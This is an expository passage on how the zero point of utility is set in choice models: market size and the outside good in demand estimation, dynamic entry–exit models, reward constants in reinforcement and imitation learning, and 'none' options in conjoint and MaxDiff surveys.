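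The application uses 2019 sales of soft drinks in 202 areas of the United States, with every area and week as a separate market. To identify the market size, Zhang relies partly on the share of local stores that carry each brand. This assumes that, after adjusting for brand, season and region, stores do not stock a brand more widely because local demand for it has risen. The estimate is about 12 servings per person per week. Zhang compares it with the 17 servings common in earlier work, and simulates a merger between the largest manufacturer and the makers of store brands:

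| Result | 12 servings (estimated) | 17 servings (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Own-price elasticity, a leading brand | −3.40 | −3.36 |
| Own-price elasticity, regular store brand | −1.89 | −2.18 |
| Lost buyers who choose the outside good, leading brand | 62.8% | 66.0% |
| Lost buyers who choose the outside good, regular store brand | 68.4% | 77.7% |
| Price rise after merger, manufacturer's brands | 2.2–2.5% | 1.6–1.7% |
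| Price rise after merger, store brands | 8.2–8.4% | 5.6% |

With the larger market, the leading brand's elasticity hardly changes, which may be why many analysts do not worry about market size, but the merger predictions are 31% lower on average. The average price coefficient changes from −9.9 to −13.0, the opposite of the direction in plain logit, and the estimated variation in price sensitivity more than doubles. Adding separate market constants did not solve the problem, because it required nearly 10,000 extra parameters and made the estimate of how much price sensitivity varies too imprecise to use.

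Actual consumption was about 8.9 servings per person per week, so a potential of 12 is plausible. But the merger was hypothetical, and nobody knows the true market size for soft drinks, so the application cannot show that the estimate is right. Zhang suggests testing the method on medicines, where researchers often know how many patients there are. The simulations also indicate that the method works best when the outside share is not too large, which makes flights a poor candidate because their outside share can reach 99%.

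Zhang also shows that if a person would never buy at any price, the analyst can either leave them out of the market or include them with a utility of minus infinity for every product, and the predicted sales are the same. The estimated market size is therefore the number of people who might buy the listed products under some conditions, or the number of servings they might buy, and the zero describes an average over those potential buyers only.

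### Working with a range of outside shares

Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang ask the analyst for a range that is sure to contain the outside share, such as "at least 60%", instead of trying to estimate a single market size. They then work out every set of results consistent with the data and some outside share in that range. They keep the rest of the standard model, including valid instruments and an assumed family of taste distributions.

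In plain logit with no information about the outside share, the constant term can take any value, though enough variation within markets still determines $\alpha$. For brand A, with $\alpha = 1$ and a price of $2, the own-price elasticity could then be anywhere between −0.67 and −2, and the share of its lost buyers who switch to B could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. We can still conclude, for example, that buyers dislike higher prices, but we can't determine the predictions a competition authority needs.

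Bugni and colleagues apply the method to tuna, using 30 products and 2,358 markets from a US grocery chain. Earlier researchers had estimated the outside share from the number of customers who visited each store, and the median was about 95%. The table shows the standard estimates, which take those figures as exact, and 90% confidence ranges under weaker assumptions:

| Quantity | Standard estimate | Outside share within 5 points of the earlier figure | Outside share at least 60% |
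|---|---|---|---|
| Constant term | −4.19 | −6.5 to −3 | −8 to −1.5 |
| Price coefficient α | 1.03 | 0.9 to 2.75 | 0.85 to 2.8 |
| Own-price elasticity, top product | −0.81 | −1.66 to −0.70 | −1.86 to −0.65 |

With an error of five points, an outside share of 95% could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, so the share of customers who bought tuna could be anywhere from almost zero to a tenth. The log-odds of buying are −2.2 when the outside share is 90%, −2.9 at 95% and −4.6 at 99%, and they fall without limit as it approaches 100%. The level of utility is therefore least certain in markets where most people buy nothing.

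The true ranges are probably even wider. The constant's lower bound of −8 was the lowest value Bugni and colleagues considered. To keep the calculation manageable, they also fixed the other parameters at the standard estimates, which rely on the same outside shares that the exercise treats as uncertain.

### The same nothing everywhere

Even a perfect count of non-buyers would not make the zero comparable between markets. The model sets the mean utility of the outside good to zero in every city and year, which assumes that buying nothing is worth the same in all of them. Suppose two cities each have 1,000 potential buyers, and the same bottled water at the same price sells 300 units in the first and 200 in the second. Its estimated utility is −0.85 in the first city and −1.39 in the second. People in the second city may like the product less, or they may have a better alternative, such as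 good tap water. Sales data fit both explanations equally well, because the inversion measures only the product's utility minus the outside good's utility in the same city.

Each market has its own zero, just as each prompt has its own constant. These zeros are the same only if the outside good is equally valuable in every market. If used cars had improved over the twenty years of car sales that Berry and colleagues studied, for example, every new car would have appeared to get worse. For cars and other durable goods, the outside good also includes buying later, so its value changes with the prices people expect.

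The meaning of the zero also depends on how the analyst defines the outside good. Zhang describes two studies of soft drinks. In one, the outside good was a shopping trip that ended without a soft drink, and in the other it was the purchase of a different beverage. A utility of zero means "as good as going home without one" in the first study and "as good as juice or water" in the second. Bugni and colleagues cite earlier work observing that the outside good can be a real economic alternative, a reference point for utilities or a purely technical device. It is clearly an anchor only when it is a real alternative.

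### Consumer surplus

Economists also use these models to estimate consumer surplus, the value in money that buyers get from a market beyond what they pay. In multinomial logit, the expected utility of a buyer's best alternative is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, plus a constant that comes from the noise. Dividing by $\alpha$, the utility of a dollar, converts it into money:

$$\text{surplus per person} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\Big(e^{\delta_0}+\sum_k e^{\delta_k}\Big) + C$$

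This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, however much they spend. Adding $c$ to every utility, including $\delta_0$, leaves all choices the same but raises the surplus by $c/\alpha$. We therefore cannot infer from choices how well off people are in total, and the constant $C$ can be any number. Setting $\delta_0$ to zero picks one value for the sake of calculation.

The analyst can estimate a difference between two situations, because $C$ cancels. If the products disappeared, only the outside good would remain, and each person would lose $\ln(1/s_0)/\alpha$. For brands A and B with $\alpha = 1$, the total loss is $458 in a market of 500 and $357 in a market of 1,000. If both prices rise by 50 cents instead, the loss is $135 in the smaller market and $126 in the larger one. These figures still depend on the assumed market size.

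The cancellation also requires the outside good to have the same value in both situations. Suppose a town of 500 potential buyers installs free water fountains, which make buying nothing worth 50 cents more to each of them. Together they are better off by $115. But sales of A and B fall as they would if both prices rose by 50 cents, so an analyst who sets the outside good's value to zero in both situations would report a loss of $135.

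## Decisions over time, where a constant changes the answer

In a single purchase, adding a constant to every utility raises the payoff by the same amount whichever product the shopper picks. An agent that acts over many steps collects the constant at each step, so it can collect more by acting for longer. If an episode (one attempt at a task) lasts $T$ steps, adding $c$ to each step's reward adds $cT$ to the total.

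Suppose a robot can tidy a room with a quick policy that takes 5 steps and earns 4 in total, or a slow policy that takes 20 steps and earns 3:

| Constant added to each step | Quick policy | Slow policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Quick |
| +0.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Slow |
| −0.1 | 3.5 | 1.0 | Quick |
| −1 | −1.0 | −17.0 | Quick |

Any constant above 0.067 makes the slow policy better. In the last row, both totals are negative, so a robot that could end the episode immediately for a total of zero should do that and leave the room untidy.

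Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at each step can change which policy is best because the reward after the episode ends stays at zero. Ending the episode therefore works like an outside option. If every episode had the same length $T$, the constant would add $cT$ to every policy's return and would cancel when policies are compared.

### Learned rewards and the length of an episode

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behavior. Their model adds up the predicted rewards within each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the two sums. Both clips in a pair had the same number of steps, so a constant added to each step's reward cancels. They set the average reward to zero, noting that the reward's zero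 point was underdetermined. They also removed variable-length episodes, because an episode's ending can reveal information about the task.

Comparisons between clips of different lengths would determine the constant, but only if raters treated the time missing from the shorter clip as worth exactly zero.

The problem also arose in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one family of methods, a discriminator network estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert, and the agent is rewarded for steps that look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the usual reward formulas each have a fixed sign. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, which encourages the agent to keep the episode going, while $\log D$ is never positive, which encourages it to finish early, whatever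 the expert did.

In their example, the expert goes from a start to a midpoint to a goal. Another policy goes back from the midpoint to the start once before finishing. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, base-10 logarithms and a fully trained discriminator, the step from start to midpoint earns 0.30, the step to the goal earns 0.48 and the step back earns nothing. If each step's reward counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the expert's path earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for every step would put the expert ahead, by 0.38 to 0.27.

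Kostrikov and colleagues also tested an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop without falling, an agent trained on this constant reward reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The reward carried no information about hopping, but because it was always positive, it favored staying upright. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, an agent trained with a positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

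Their remedy was to treat the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, which the agent then receives forever. Adding a constant to every reward, including that one, raises the value of every policy equally. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a practical drawback, which is that someone has to modify each environment to include the extra state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) instead proposes changing the reward formula.

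The standard recipe for training language models mostly avoids the problem because the reward model scores each finished response once, so a constant adds as much to a short response as to a long one. The constant would matter if a developer scored every step of a model's reasoning and added up the scores.

### One free number for every state

Economists face a related problem when they study decisions with lasting effects, such as whether a firm enters a market or a farmer plants crops. They use dynamic discrete choice models. In each period the chooser observes a state $x$, such as the level of demand, and picks an action $a$. The action brings a payoff $\pi(a,x)$ now and affects the next state, $x'$. Payoffs one period later count for $\beta$ times as much, where $\beta$ is less than one. The value of an action is

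$$v(a,x) = \pi(a,x) + \beta\, E[V(x')\,|\,a,x]$$

where $V(x')$ is the value of being in the next state and choosing well from then on, and $E$ is the average over the states that could come next. With the usual Gumbel noise, choices follow multinomial logit, with these values as the utilities.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give two reasons why behavior does not determine the payoffs. As in a static model, we can infer only differences in $v$ from choices. Even if we knew $v$, we could not tell how much of it came from the current payoff and how much from future payoffs. With 2 actions and 6 states there are 12 payoffs, but the observed choices give only 6 independent probabilities, so 6 payoffs remain free. In general, one payoff per state remains free, even if the analyst knows $\beta$ and the distribution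 of the noise.

Their equations imply a simple form for all the payoffs that fit the same behavior. Take any function $\lambda(x)$ of the state and define

$$\pi'(a,x) = \pi(a,x) + \lambda(x) - \beta\, E[\lambda(x')\,|\,a,x]$$

Suppose the value of every state $x$ rises by $\lambda(x)$. The future part of $v(a,x)$ then rises by $\beta E[\lambda(x')|a,x]$, which cancels the last term and leaves $v(a,x)+\lambda(x)$. Every action in state $x$ gains the same amount, so the chooser behaves as before, and the value of the state rises by $\lambda(x)$, as we supposed.

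When $\beta$ is zero, only $\lambda(x)$ remains, which is the same ambiguity as a reward model's separate constant for each prompt. When $\lambda$ is the same in every state, all payoffs rise equally and behavior stays the same. But when $\beta$ is positive and $\lambda$ differs between states, the change moves payoffs between periods. For example, a firm might receive more when it leaves a market and pay more when it enters.

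In a static demand model, setting the outside good's utility to zero does not affect the differences in utility between products. Many analysts do the same in dynamic models and set the payoff of the outside action to zero in every state. Some $\lambda$ always achieves this, so the zero can never be ruled out from behavior alone. But the same $\lambda$ changes the other payoffs by amounts that depend on which states each action leads to, so the zero is a real restriction. For a firm, it could mean that the owner gets nothing for the buildings and machines when the firm closes.

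### A firm that can enter or leave a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues work through such a firm. Each period it decides whether to be active. Entering costs 9, an active firm from then on pays a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10 from selling its assets. Its profit before fixed costs depends on whether demand is high, medium or low, and the analyst already knows it from prices and sales. With $\beta = 0.95$, these three sets of costs produce exactly the same behavior:

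| Quantity | True value | Estimate with scrap value set to 0 | Estimate with fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost per period | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |

For a firm that was active in the previous period, the first column of estimates uses $\lambda = -10$ and the second uses $\lambda = 110$. Both use $\lambda = 0$ for a firm that was inactive. With $\lambda = -10$, the scrap value falls from 10 to 0. A firm that enters now will be active next period, so its payoff rises by $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$, which turns an entry cost of 9 into a subsidy of 0.5. A firm that stays loses 10 and gains 9.5, so its fixed cost appears to be 0.5 higher.

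The negative entry cost makes sense within the model. If a firm gets nothing when it leaves, entering is less attractive, so the model can fit the observed entries only with a lower entry cost.

In *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) derive general formulas for a similar model in which new firms start trading at once. If the scrap value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is the true entry cost minus the true scrap value. The estimated fixed cost is the true fixed cost plus today's true scrap value, minus the discounted true scrap value expected next period. If the fixed cost is set to zero, the estimated entry cost and scrap value both include the discounted true fixed costs of staying in business forever.

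They found that setting the scrap value to zero was the most common choice in applied work, including earlier papers by each of them. Other economists set the fixed cost to zero, so entry costs in the two groups of papers measure different things.

### Which predictions survive

An economist may not care about the costs themselves if the model still predicts the effect of a policy correctly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compare two entry subsidies. The first pays each new firm 0.9. The second covers 10% of the entry cost, which also comes to 0.9, since the true cost is 9. The table shows what each set of costs predicts:

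| Prediction | No subsidy | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry at low demand, subsidy of 0.9 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry at low demand, 10% subsidy | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance of staying at medium demand, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Chance of staying at medium demand, 10% subsidy | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |

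The fixed subsidy gives the same prediction under all three normalizations. Two sets of payoffs that differed by $\lambda(x) - \beta E[\lambda(x')|a,x]$ before the subsidy still differ by that amount afterward, so they still imply the same behavior. The percentage subsidy depends on the entry cost, which the data could not determine. With no scrap value, the entry cost is −0.5, so a ten percent subsidy is a small tax and the model predicts less entry. With no fixed cost, the entry cost is 113.5, so the subsidy is 11.35 and the model predicts that firms will repeatedly enter and leave to collect it.

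Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of change to payoffs are safe regardless of how the actions affect future states: adding amounts known in advance, multiplying every payoff by the same number, and adding the same number to every payoff. Removing an action is also safe if the remaining actions lead to the same states as before. Adding an action is generally unsafe because behavior does not reveal the level of the new action's payoff relative to the old ones. Giving one market the entry costs of another is also generally unsafe. In their example, this change in entry costs raises the true chance of entry at low demand from 73% to 91%, but the two sets of estimates predict 82% and almost 100%.

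Changes in how states evolve are usually unsafe too. The term $\beta E[\lambda(x')|a,x]$ uses the old probabilities of reaching each state, so it no longer cancels when those probabilities change. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove that a change in $\beta$ causes the same problem. They illustrate this with firms that need to own land, such as hotels, and ask what would happen if average land prices were 10% lower. At any given current price, the true model predicts less entry, because firms wait for land to get cheaper, and more exit, because owners want to sell before their land loses value.

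With the scrap value set to zero, the model predicts the opposite, a rise in the chance of entry from 5.3% to 7.3% at the original average price. In the true model, an owner who stays gives up the chance to sell the land now, but this loss appears in the estimates as a fixed cost that rises with the price of land. Cheaper land in future therefore lowers the estimated fixed cost and makes entry more attractive.

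The effect of a change in how demand evolves can be safe to predict if demand affects only the separately measured profits, not the scrap value or other unknown costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirm this in their example, where both sets of estimates predict the true response.

Predicting the firm's behavior correctly does not guarantee a correct estimate of its gain in value. If every payoff doubles, we can predict the firm's behavior, but the unknown term $\lambda(x)$ in its value becomes $2\lambda(x)$, so the gain still contains $\lambda(x)$ and remains unknown. A subsidy of a known amount leaves $\lambda(x)$ unchanged, so $\lambda(x)$ cancels when we subtract the old value from the new one.

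### The same family in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behavior, much as economists infer a firm's payoffs. Skalse and colleagues, whose work on sufficient data came up earlier, obtain a matching result for an agent whose choices include the kind of noise assumed here. One change they cannot rule out is potential shaping, which adds $\beta\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$ to the reward for moving from $x$ to $x'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. If $\Phi = -\lambda$, this has the same average as the term that economists cannot determine. (For an agent that never makes mistakes, behavior reveals even less, since any behavior is optimal if every reward is zero.)

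Potential shaping uses the state the agent actually reaches, so it still cancels if actions start to lead to different states. The economists' version no longer cancels in that case, because it uses an average over the old probabilities. We cannot distinguish the two from behavior in one environment, because the agent responds only to each action's average reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore find a second ambiguity, in how an action's reward is divided among the states that could follow it. A learned reward can reproduce an agent's behavior perfectly where the agent was observed and still predict the wrong behavior elsewhere, as in the land-price example.

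### Narrowing the range

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest starting with weak assumptions, for example that no cost or scrap value is negative. In the example of the firm, if costs do not vary with demand, this assumption puts the scrap value between 0.5 and 120, the entry cost between 0 and 113.5, and the fixed cost between 0 and 6. These ranges rule out the common assumption that the scrap value is zero, but a 10% entry subsidy could still be worth anything from 0 to 11.4. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for calculating such ranges for the predicted effects of a policy in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*.

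Another approach is to find something that changes future conditions without changing current costs. For example, better local schools might raise future land prices without affecting a hotel's fixed cost. If the schools also affect at most one of the entry cost and the scrap value, comparing markets with different schools can show how the scrap value varies with the price of land, although one constant remains free.

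Sale prices can supply an anchor, because the price of a firm or a field is evidence about $V(x)$, the value of being in state $x$. Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply this to American farmland, where owners choose each year whether to plant crops. The standard approach sets the cost of choosing "no crops" to zero, however long the field has been out of crops. They estimated one model with these zeros and another that used land prices instead, and the estimates from the second model rejected the zeros.

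Both models predict that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 6%, because the rise changes only a part of the payoff that can be determined from behavior. They disagree about a policy resembling a fertilizer tax. Leaving a field without crops for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertilizer, and the simulated tax equals a tenth of that benefit. The model with zeros estimates that planting costs $2,584 an acre after a year without crops and $722 after a year with them. The benefit is therefore negative, so the tax becomes a subsidy and the model predicts 32% more cropland. The model with land prices estimates these costs at $1,119 and $1,229, and predicts less cropland.

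The second set of costs is more believable, but it assumes that a field's price equals its value to a farmer. If buyers also pay for the chance to build houses on some fields, the model will count part of that extra payment as a return from farming.

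## Adding "none of these" to a choice survey

Unlike sales records, a survey can count refusals, because the researcher can include "none of these" among the alternatives.

Market researchers usually do this with choice-based conjoint surveys, which describe each product by a few attributes, such as brand and price, and ask respondents to choose one product from each of several sets. Haaijer and Wedel, in *Conjoint Choice Experiments*, list 17 applications, from toothpaste to houses. Six of them offered "none", three offered "other", one offered the respondent's own current product, five repeated a fixed product in every set, and two had no such alternative. A fixed product puts all the sets on one scale but can't show whether anyone would buy, so it suits studies that take a purchase for granted, such as one asking which trip people would prefer if they were going on holiday.

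### Forced choice, "none" and dual response

Suppose 100 people must choose between two coffee makers that are identical except that one costs $40 and the other $80. In this forced choice, 75 take the cheaper model and 25 the more expensive one. The gap in utility is $\ln(75/25) = 1.10$, and the zero point is unknown.

Suppose the researcher adds "none of these", and 30 people choose the cheap model, 10 the expensive one and 60 neither. With the utility of "none" set to zero, the models' utilities are $\ln(30/60) = -0.69$ and $\ln(10/60) = -1.79$. The gap between them is still 1.10. This is Berry's inversion again, except that the researcher counts the people who chose neither model instead of inferring their number from a guess about the size of the market.

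The drawback is that the 60 people who refused did not say which coffee maker they liked better. Only 40 answers now help estimate the gap, so its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, rises from 0.23 to 0.37.

Dual response avoids this loss by asking respondents first to pick the best product and then to say whether they would buy. In the example, all 100 people reveal which model they prefer, so the standard error goes back to 0.23, and the second answer still shows that 40 would buy. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, compared this format with the single question and found efficiency gains in simulations. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, suggest that the format could also improve data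 quality because respondents seem to learn from answering forced choices.

To combine the two answers, the analyst has to assume that both depend on the same utilities. Multinomial logit then predicts that people who prefer the cheap model and people who prefer the expensive one are equally likely to buy, which the data can contradict. In the example, 30 of the 75 and 10 of the 25 would buy, which is 40% of each group.

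*Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hung, Liu and colleagues, found evidence against that assumption. Respondents applied a budget limit when they answered the second question but not the first. Someone might therefore prefer the $80 model, refuse to buy it because it costs too much, and still be willing to buy the $40 one. A yes-or-no question about the favorite would count this person as a non-buyer. Brazell and colleagues' version, in which respondents choose again among all the products and "none", would count them as a buyer of the $40 model.

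### Why "none" needs its own constant

In a conjoint model, a product's utility is the sum of the values of its attributes. "None" has no brand, price or capacity, so analysts often enter it as a row of zeros. Haaijer and Wedel warn that this can bias the estimates, because a zero may already stand for something else.

They mean effects coding, a common scheme that here enters the low price as +1 and the high price as −1, so the two coffee makers have utilities of $b$ and $-b$. A price code of zero then means a price halfway between the two in utility. If "none" is coded as all zeros and has no constant of its own, the model assumes that buying nothing is exactly as good as buying an average coffee maker.

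With this mistake, the estimate of $b$ that makes the data most likely solves

$$\frac{e^{b}-e^{-b}}{1+e^{b}+e^{-b}} = 0.30 - 0.10$$

where the right-hand side is the cheap model's lead in the survey. The solution is $b = 0.30$. Here is how the two versions compare:

| Quantity | Survey | "None" with a constant | "None" as zeros only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the cheap model | 30% | 30% | 44% |
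| Choose the expensive model | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Choose neither | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Gap in utility between the models | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.61 |

The model without a constant underestimates refusals by almost half. It also makes people look much less sensitive to price, because it uses only one number to fit both the refusals and the price effect.

Adding a constant for "none" solves the problem. The estimates become 0.55 for the cheap model, −0.55 for the expensive one and 1.24 for "none", and subtracting 1.24 from all three gives the earlier values of −0.69, −1.79 and 0. Giving every brand its own constant also works, because each brand is then measured directly against "none".

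*None Option/Dual-Response None*, from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, describes a separate utility for "none" that rises as respondents choose it more often. With effects coding, this number depends on which products the researcher tested, because it measures the distance from their average. In a survey about coffee makers, adding some terrible models would lower that average and so raise the utility of "none", even if respondents were just as keen to buy. The analyst should therefore report each product's utility minus that of "none".

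Another way to model "none" is to put the products in a nest, meaning a group of alternatives that are closer substitutes for each other than for anything outside it. Respondents in this model decide whether to buy and then which product to buy. With "none" at zero, the chance of refusing is

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{1}{1+\big(\sum_k e^{u_k/\lambda}\big)^{\lambda}}$$

The dissimilarity coefficient $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the formula is ordinary multinomial logit. Suppose half of respondents would buy a white coffee maker, and the researcher adds an identical one in black. Multinomial logit predicts that refusals fall from 50% to 33%, the same error as in the bus problem. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they fall to 41%, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 they stay close to 50%.

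Haaijer and Wedel present the nest as an alternative to the constant, since each adds one parameter. *The 'no-choice' alternative in conjoint choice experiments* (Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel, 2001) discusses which is preferable. The nest alone would not be enough for the two coffee makers. With utilities of $b$ and $-b$, the sum in the formula is always at least 2, so the model can never predict that more than half of respondents refuse, but 60% did. An analyst who wants realistic substitution and the right level would need the nest and the constant together.

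### Other reasons to choose nothing

So far, we have treated a refusal as a sign that a product is worth less to the respondent than buying nothing. But people may also refuse because the survey bores them, or because the choice is hard and "none" lets them skip it quickly. Haaijer and Wedel mention both reasons but also cite a 1996 analysis of several conjoint surveys that found no evidence of this.

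These reasons can change the sign of a utility. Suppose 40 of the 60 people who refused both coffee makers would have refused anything to finish the survey sooner. Without them, the cheap model's utility is $\ln(30/20) = 0.41$ instead of −0.69. The gap between the models is still 1.10, so comparing the two products would not reveal the problem.

Random utility models can be tested by adding a product to the survey. If the utilities stay the same, the share of people who choose "none" can't increase, because "none" now competes with one more option. *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) reported cases in which that share did increase. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes the experiments in detail.

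In one of them, students imagined passing a one-day sale while thinking of buying a CD player. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99 or wait until they learned more. Another group could also buy a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, and a third saw an inferior Aiwa at $105 next to the Sony. The last column gives the utility of the Sony if we set waiting to zero:

| On offer | Students | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited | Implied utility of the Sony |
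|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony only | 121 | 66% | – | 34% | 0.66 |
| Sony and better Aiwa | 124 | 27% | 27% | 46% | −0.53 |
| Sony and inferior Aiwa | 62 | 73% | 3% | 24% | 1.11 |

If independence of irrelevant alternatives held, the last column would be the same in every row, apart from sampling error. Instead, the same player at the same price is better than waiting in two rows and worse in the other.

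The second player may have given students a sensible reason to wait, since a good Aiwa at a low price might suggest that other bargains are available. Tversky and Shafir therefore ran a version with real rewards and no option to wait. Eighty students earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire. Some could swap the money for a metal pen worth a little over $2, and 75% of them did. The others could swap it for either that pen or a pair of plastic pens of similar value, and only 47% of them did.

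Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, ran seven experiments to find out what makes people put off a choice. He argued that it is uncertainty about which product is best, so people should choose nothing more often when the products are about equally attractive. The table shows the average change over four choices in five of the experiments:

| Change to the task | Students | Change in the share who chose nothing |
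|---|---|---|
| Add an equally attractive product | 190 | +11 points |
| Add a clearly worse product | 190 | −14 points |
| Rate every feature of both products first | 190 | +17 points |
| Allow people to take both products | 280 | −21 points |
| Practice putting a dollar value on features, with two similar products | 190 | −15 points |
| The same practice, with one product clearly better | 160 | −3 points (not significant) |

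The first two rows come from the same experiment. To rule out learning about the market as the explanation, Dhar repeated it with 300 students who had all seen the same five products beforehand. For laptops, 32% chose nothing when offered one laptop, 46–48% when offered two equally attractive ones, and 12% when the second was worse. In the remaining experiment, 30 students thought aloud as they chose. Those who turned down two equally attractive products had said about as much in favor of one as of the other.

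These results would be a serious problem for anyone using "none" as a zero, because the zero would depend on how the researcher combined products into sets. Standard survey design advice would make the problem worse. Haaijer and Wedel recommend sets of products with similar utilities, because close choices give more precise estimates of the utility differences, but Dhar's students chose nothing most often when faced with such sets.

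*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) later re-examined the published data and reported 40 new replications with 26,703 participants. The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate, including the effects of adding a second product and of replacing a worse product with a competitive one. The new samples were far larger than the original ones, so a researcher should not correct a survey by the 11 or 21 points in Dhar's table.

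A refusal doesn't necessarily reflect low utility. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people postponed important decisions more often than unimportant ones, regardless of the options, unless one was clearly best. They did so even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. If this carries over to surveys, people will choose "none" more often for houses than for batteries, even if the houses are just as good a buy.

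Researchers can check for such effects by showing the same product alone, with a close rival and with a poor one, and seeing whether its utility relative to "none" stays the same. Veldwijk and colleagues recommend simplifying the questions and asking respondents afterward why they opted out. Campbell and Erdem (2018) argue in *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments* that researchers, particularly in health, have paid too little attention to opt-out behavior in their models.

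### Anchored best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, compares a long list of items by showing respondents a few at a time and asking them to mark the best and the worst. Each question gives more information than a single choice would, but still only about differences in utility between the items.

Anchored versions add a threshold, such as "I would buy this", and estimate where it lies among the items. In direct anchoring, respondents answer all the best–worst questions and then say whether they would buy each item. Indirect anchoring adds a question to every screen about whether they would buy all, some or none of the items on it.

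Q Research Software's *Anchored MaxDiff* fits the answers by adding an artificial item called "Zero" to each question. Suppose a respondent sees items A, B, C and D and marks A as best and D as worst. If the respondent would buy all four, Zero goes below D. If they would buy none, Zero goes above A. If they would buy only some, Zero goes between A and D, but we don't know whether B and C each belong above or below it. Direct anchoring resolves this with a yes-or-no question about each item.

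Sawtooth Software's *All presentations* lists two further methods in which respondents pick only the best item. One includes a "none" alternative on the same screen, and the other asks a follow-up question about buying.

Anchoring also brings back a problem that best–worst scaling was meant to avoid. Some people give high marks to everything on a rating scale, which they can't do when they have to name one best and one worst item. With anchoring, an agreeable respondent can again say yes to every question about buying. Sawtooth Software warns that groups of respondents may then appear to differ in their tastes when they really differ in how readily they agree. It suggests using the unanchored scores to divide customers into groups, and the anchored scores only to describe the groups afterward.

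### Do stated refusals match real ones?

In *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, Schramm and Lichters (2024) tested both kinds of anchoring against choices with real consequences. They asked 448 people in Germany about 16 PlayStation 5 games with prices attached. Each participant answered 16 best–worst questions with direct or indirect anchoring. One in 40 would win €55 to pay for a chosen game and would keep the change.

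For half of the participants, the best–worst answers could decide what they won. For the other half, these answers were hypothetical. Everyone then made the same further choices with real stakes, and Schramm and Lichters tried to predict these from the earlier answers. The table covers the three tasks in which participants chose a game or bought nothing:

| Anchoring and stakes | Choices predicted correctly | Predicted a purchase, but participant bought nothing | Average rank of "no purchase" among 17 alternatives |
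|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, real | 64% | 10% | 5th |
| Indirect, real | 66% | 10% | 1st |
| Direct, hypothetical | 46% | 22% | 13th |
| Indirect, hypothetical | 50% | 22% | 2nd |

The opposite mistake, predicting no purchase when the participant bought a game, occurred in only 1–5% of cases. People with nothing at stake were therefore too willing to say they would buy. Real stakes roughly halved this error. The test was also easier than an ordinary purchase, since participants were spending a possible prize rather than their own money.

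The form of anchoring did not significantly affect the accuracy of the predictions, but it changed the average position of the zero a lot. An analyst who looked only at the indirect results might conclude that people did not want the games. Schramm and Lichters suggest several explanations. About two-thirds or more of the indirect answers were "some", which leaves the middle items unplaced. Most participants also contradicted themselves at least once by implying on one screen that they would buy a game and on another that they would not.

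A researcher who has real sales from a test market can use them to correct the zero. Suppose 40% of survey respondents say they would buy one of the two coffee makers, but only 20% do so when both are sold in the test market. The log-odds of refusing are $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ in the survey and $\ln(80/20) = 1.39$ in the market, so the utility of "none" should rise by 0.98. This correction assumes that respondents overstated their interest in both models equally. If they also worried less about spending $80 than they would in a shop, the utility gap between the models is wrong too, and changing the constant for "none" won't correct it.

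### What refusing should mean

Even honest and careful respondents need to know what they get if they refuse. Suppose a new coffee maker is worth 2 more to each of three people than having none. The first person's old machine has broken and they would go without, so the new one has a utility of 2 relative to refusing. The second owns a machine worth 3, so the new one's utility is −1. The third would buy a machine worth 2.5 from another shop, so it is −0.5. All three could tick the same "none" box, and the average of their utilities would be wrong for each of them.

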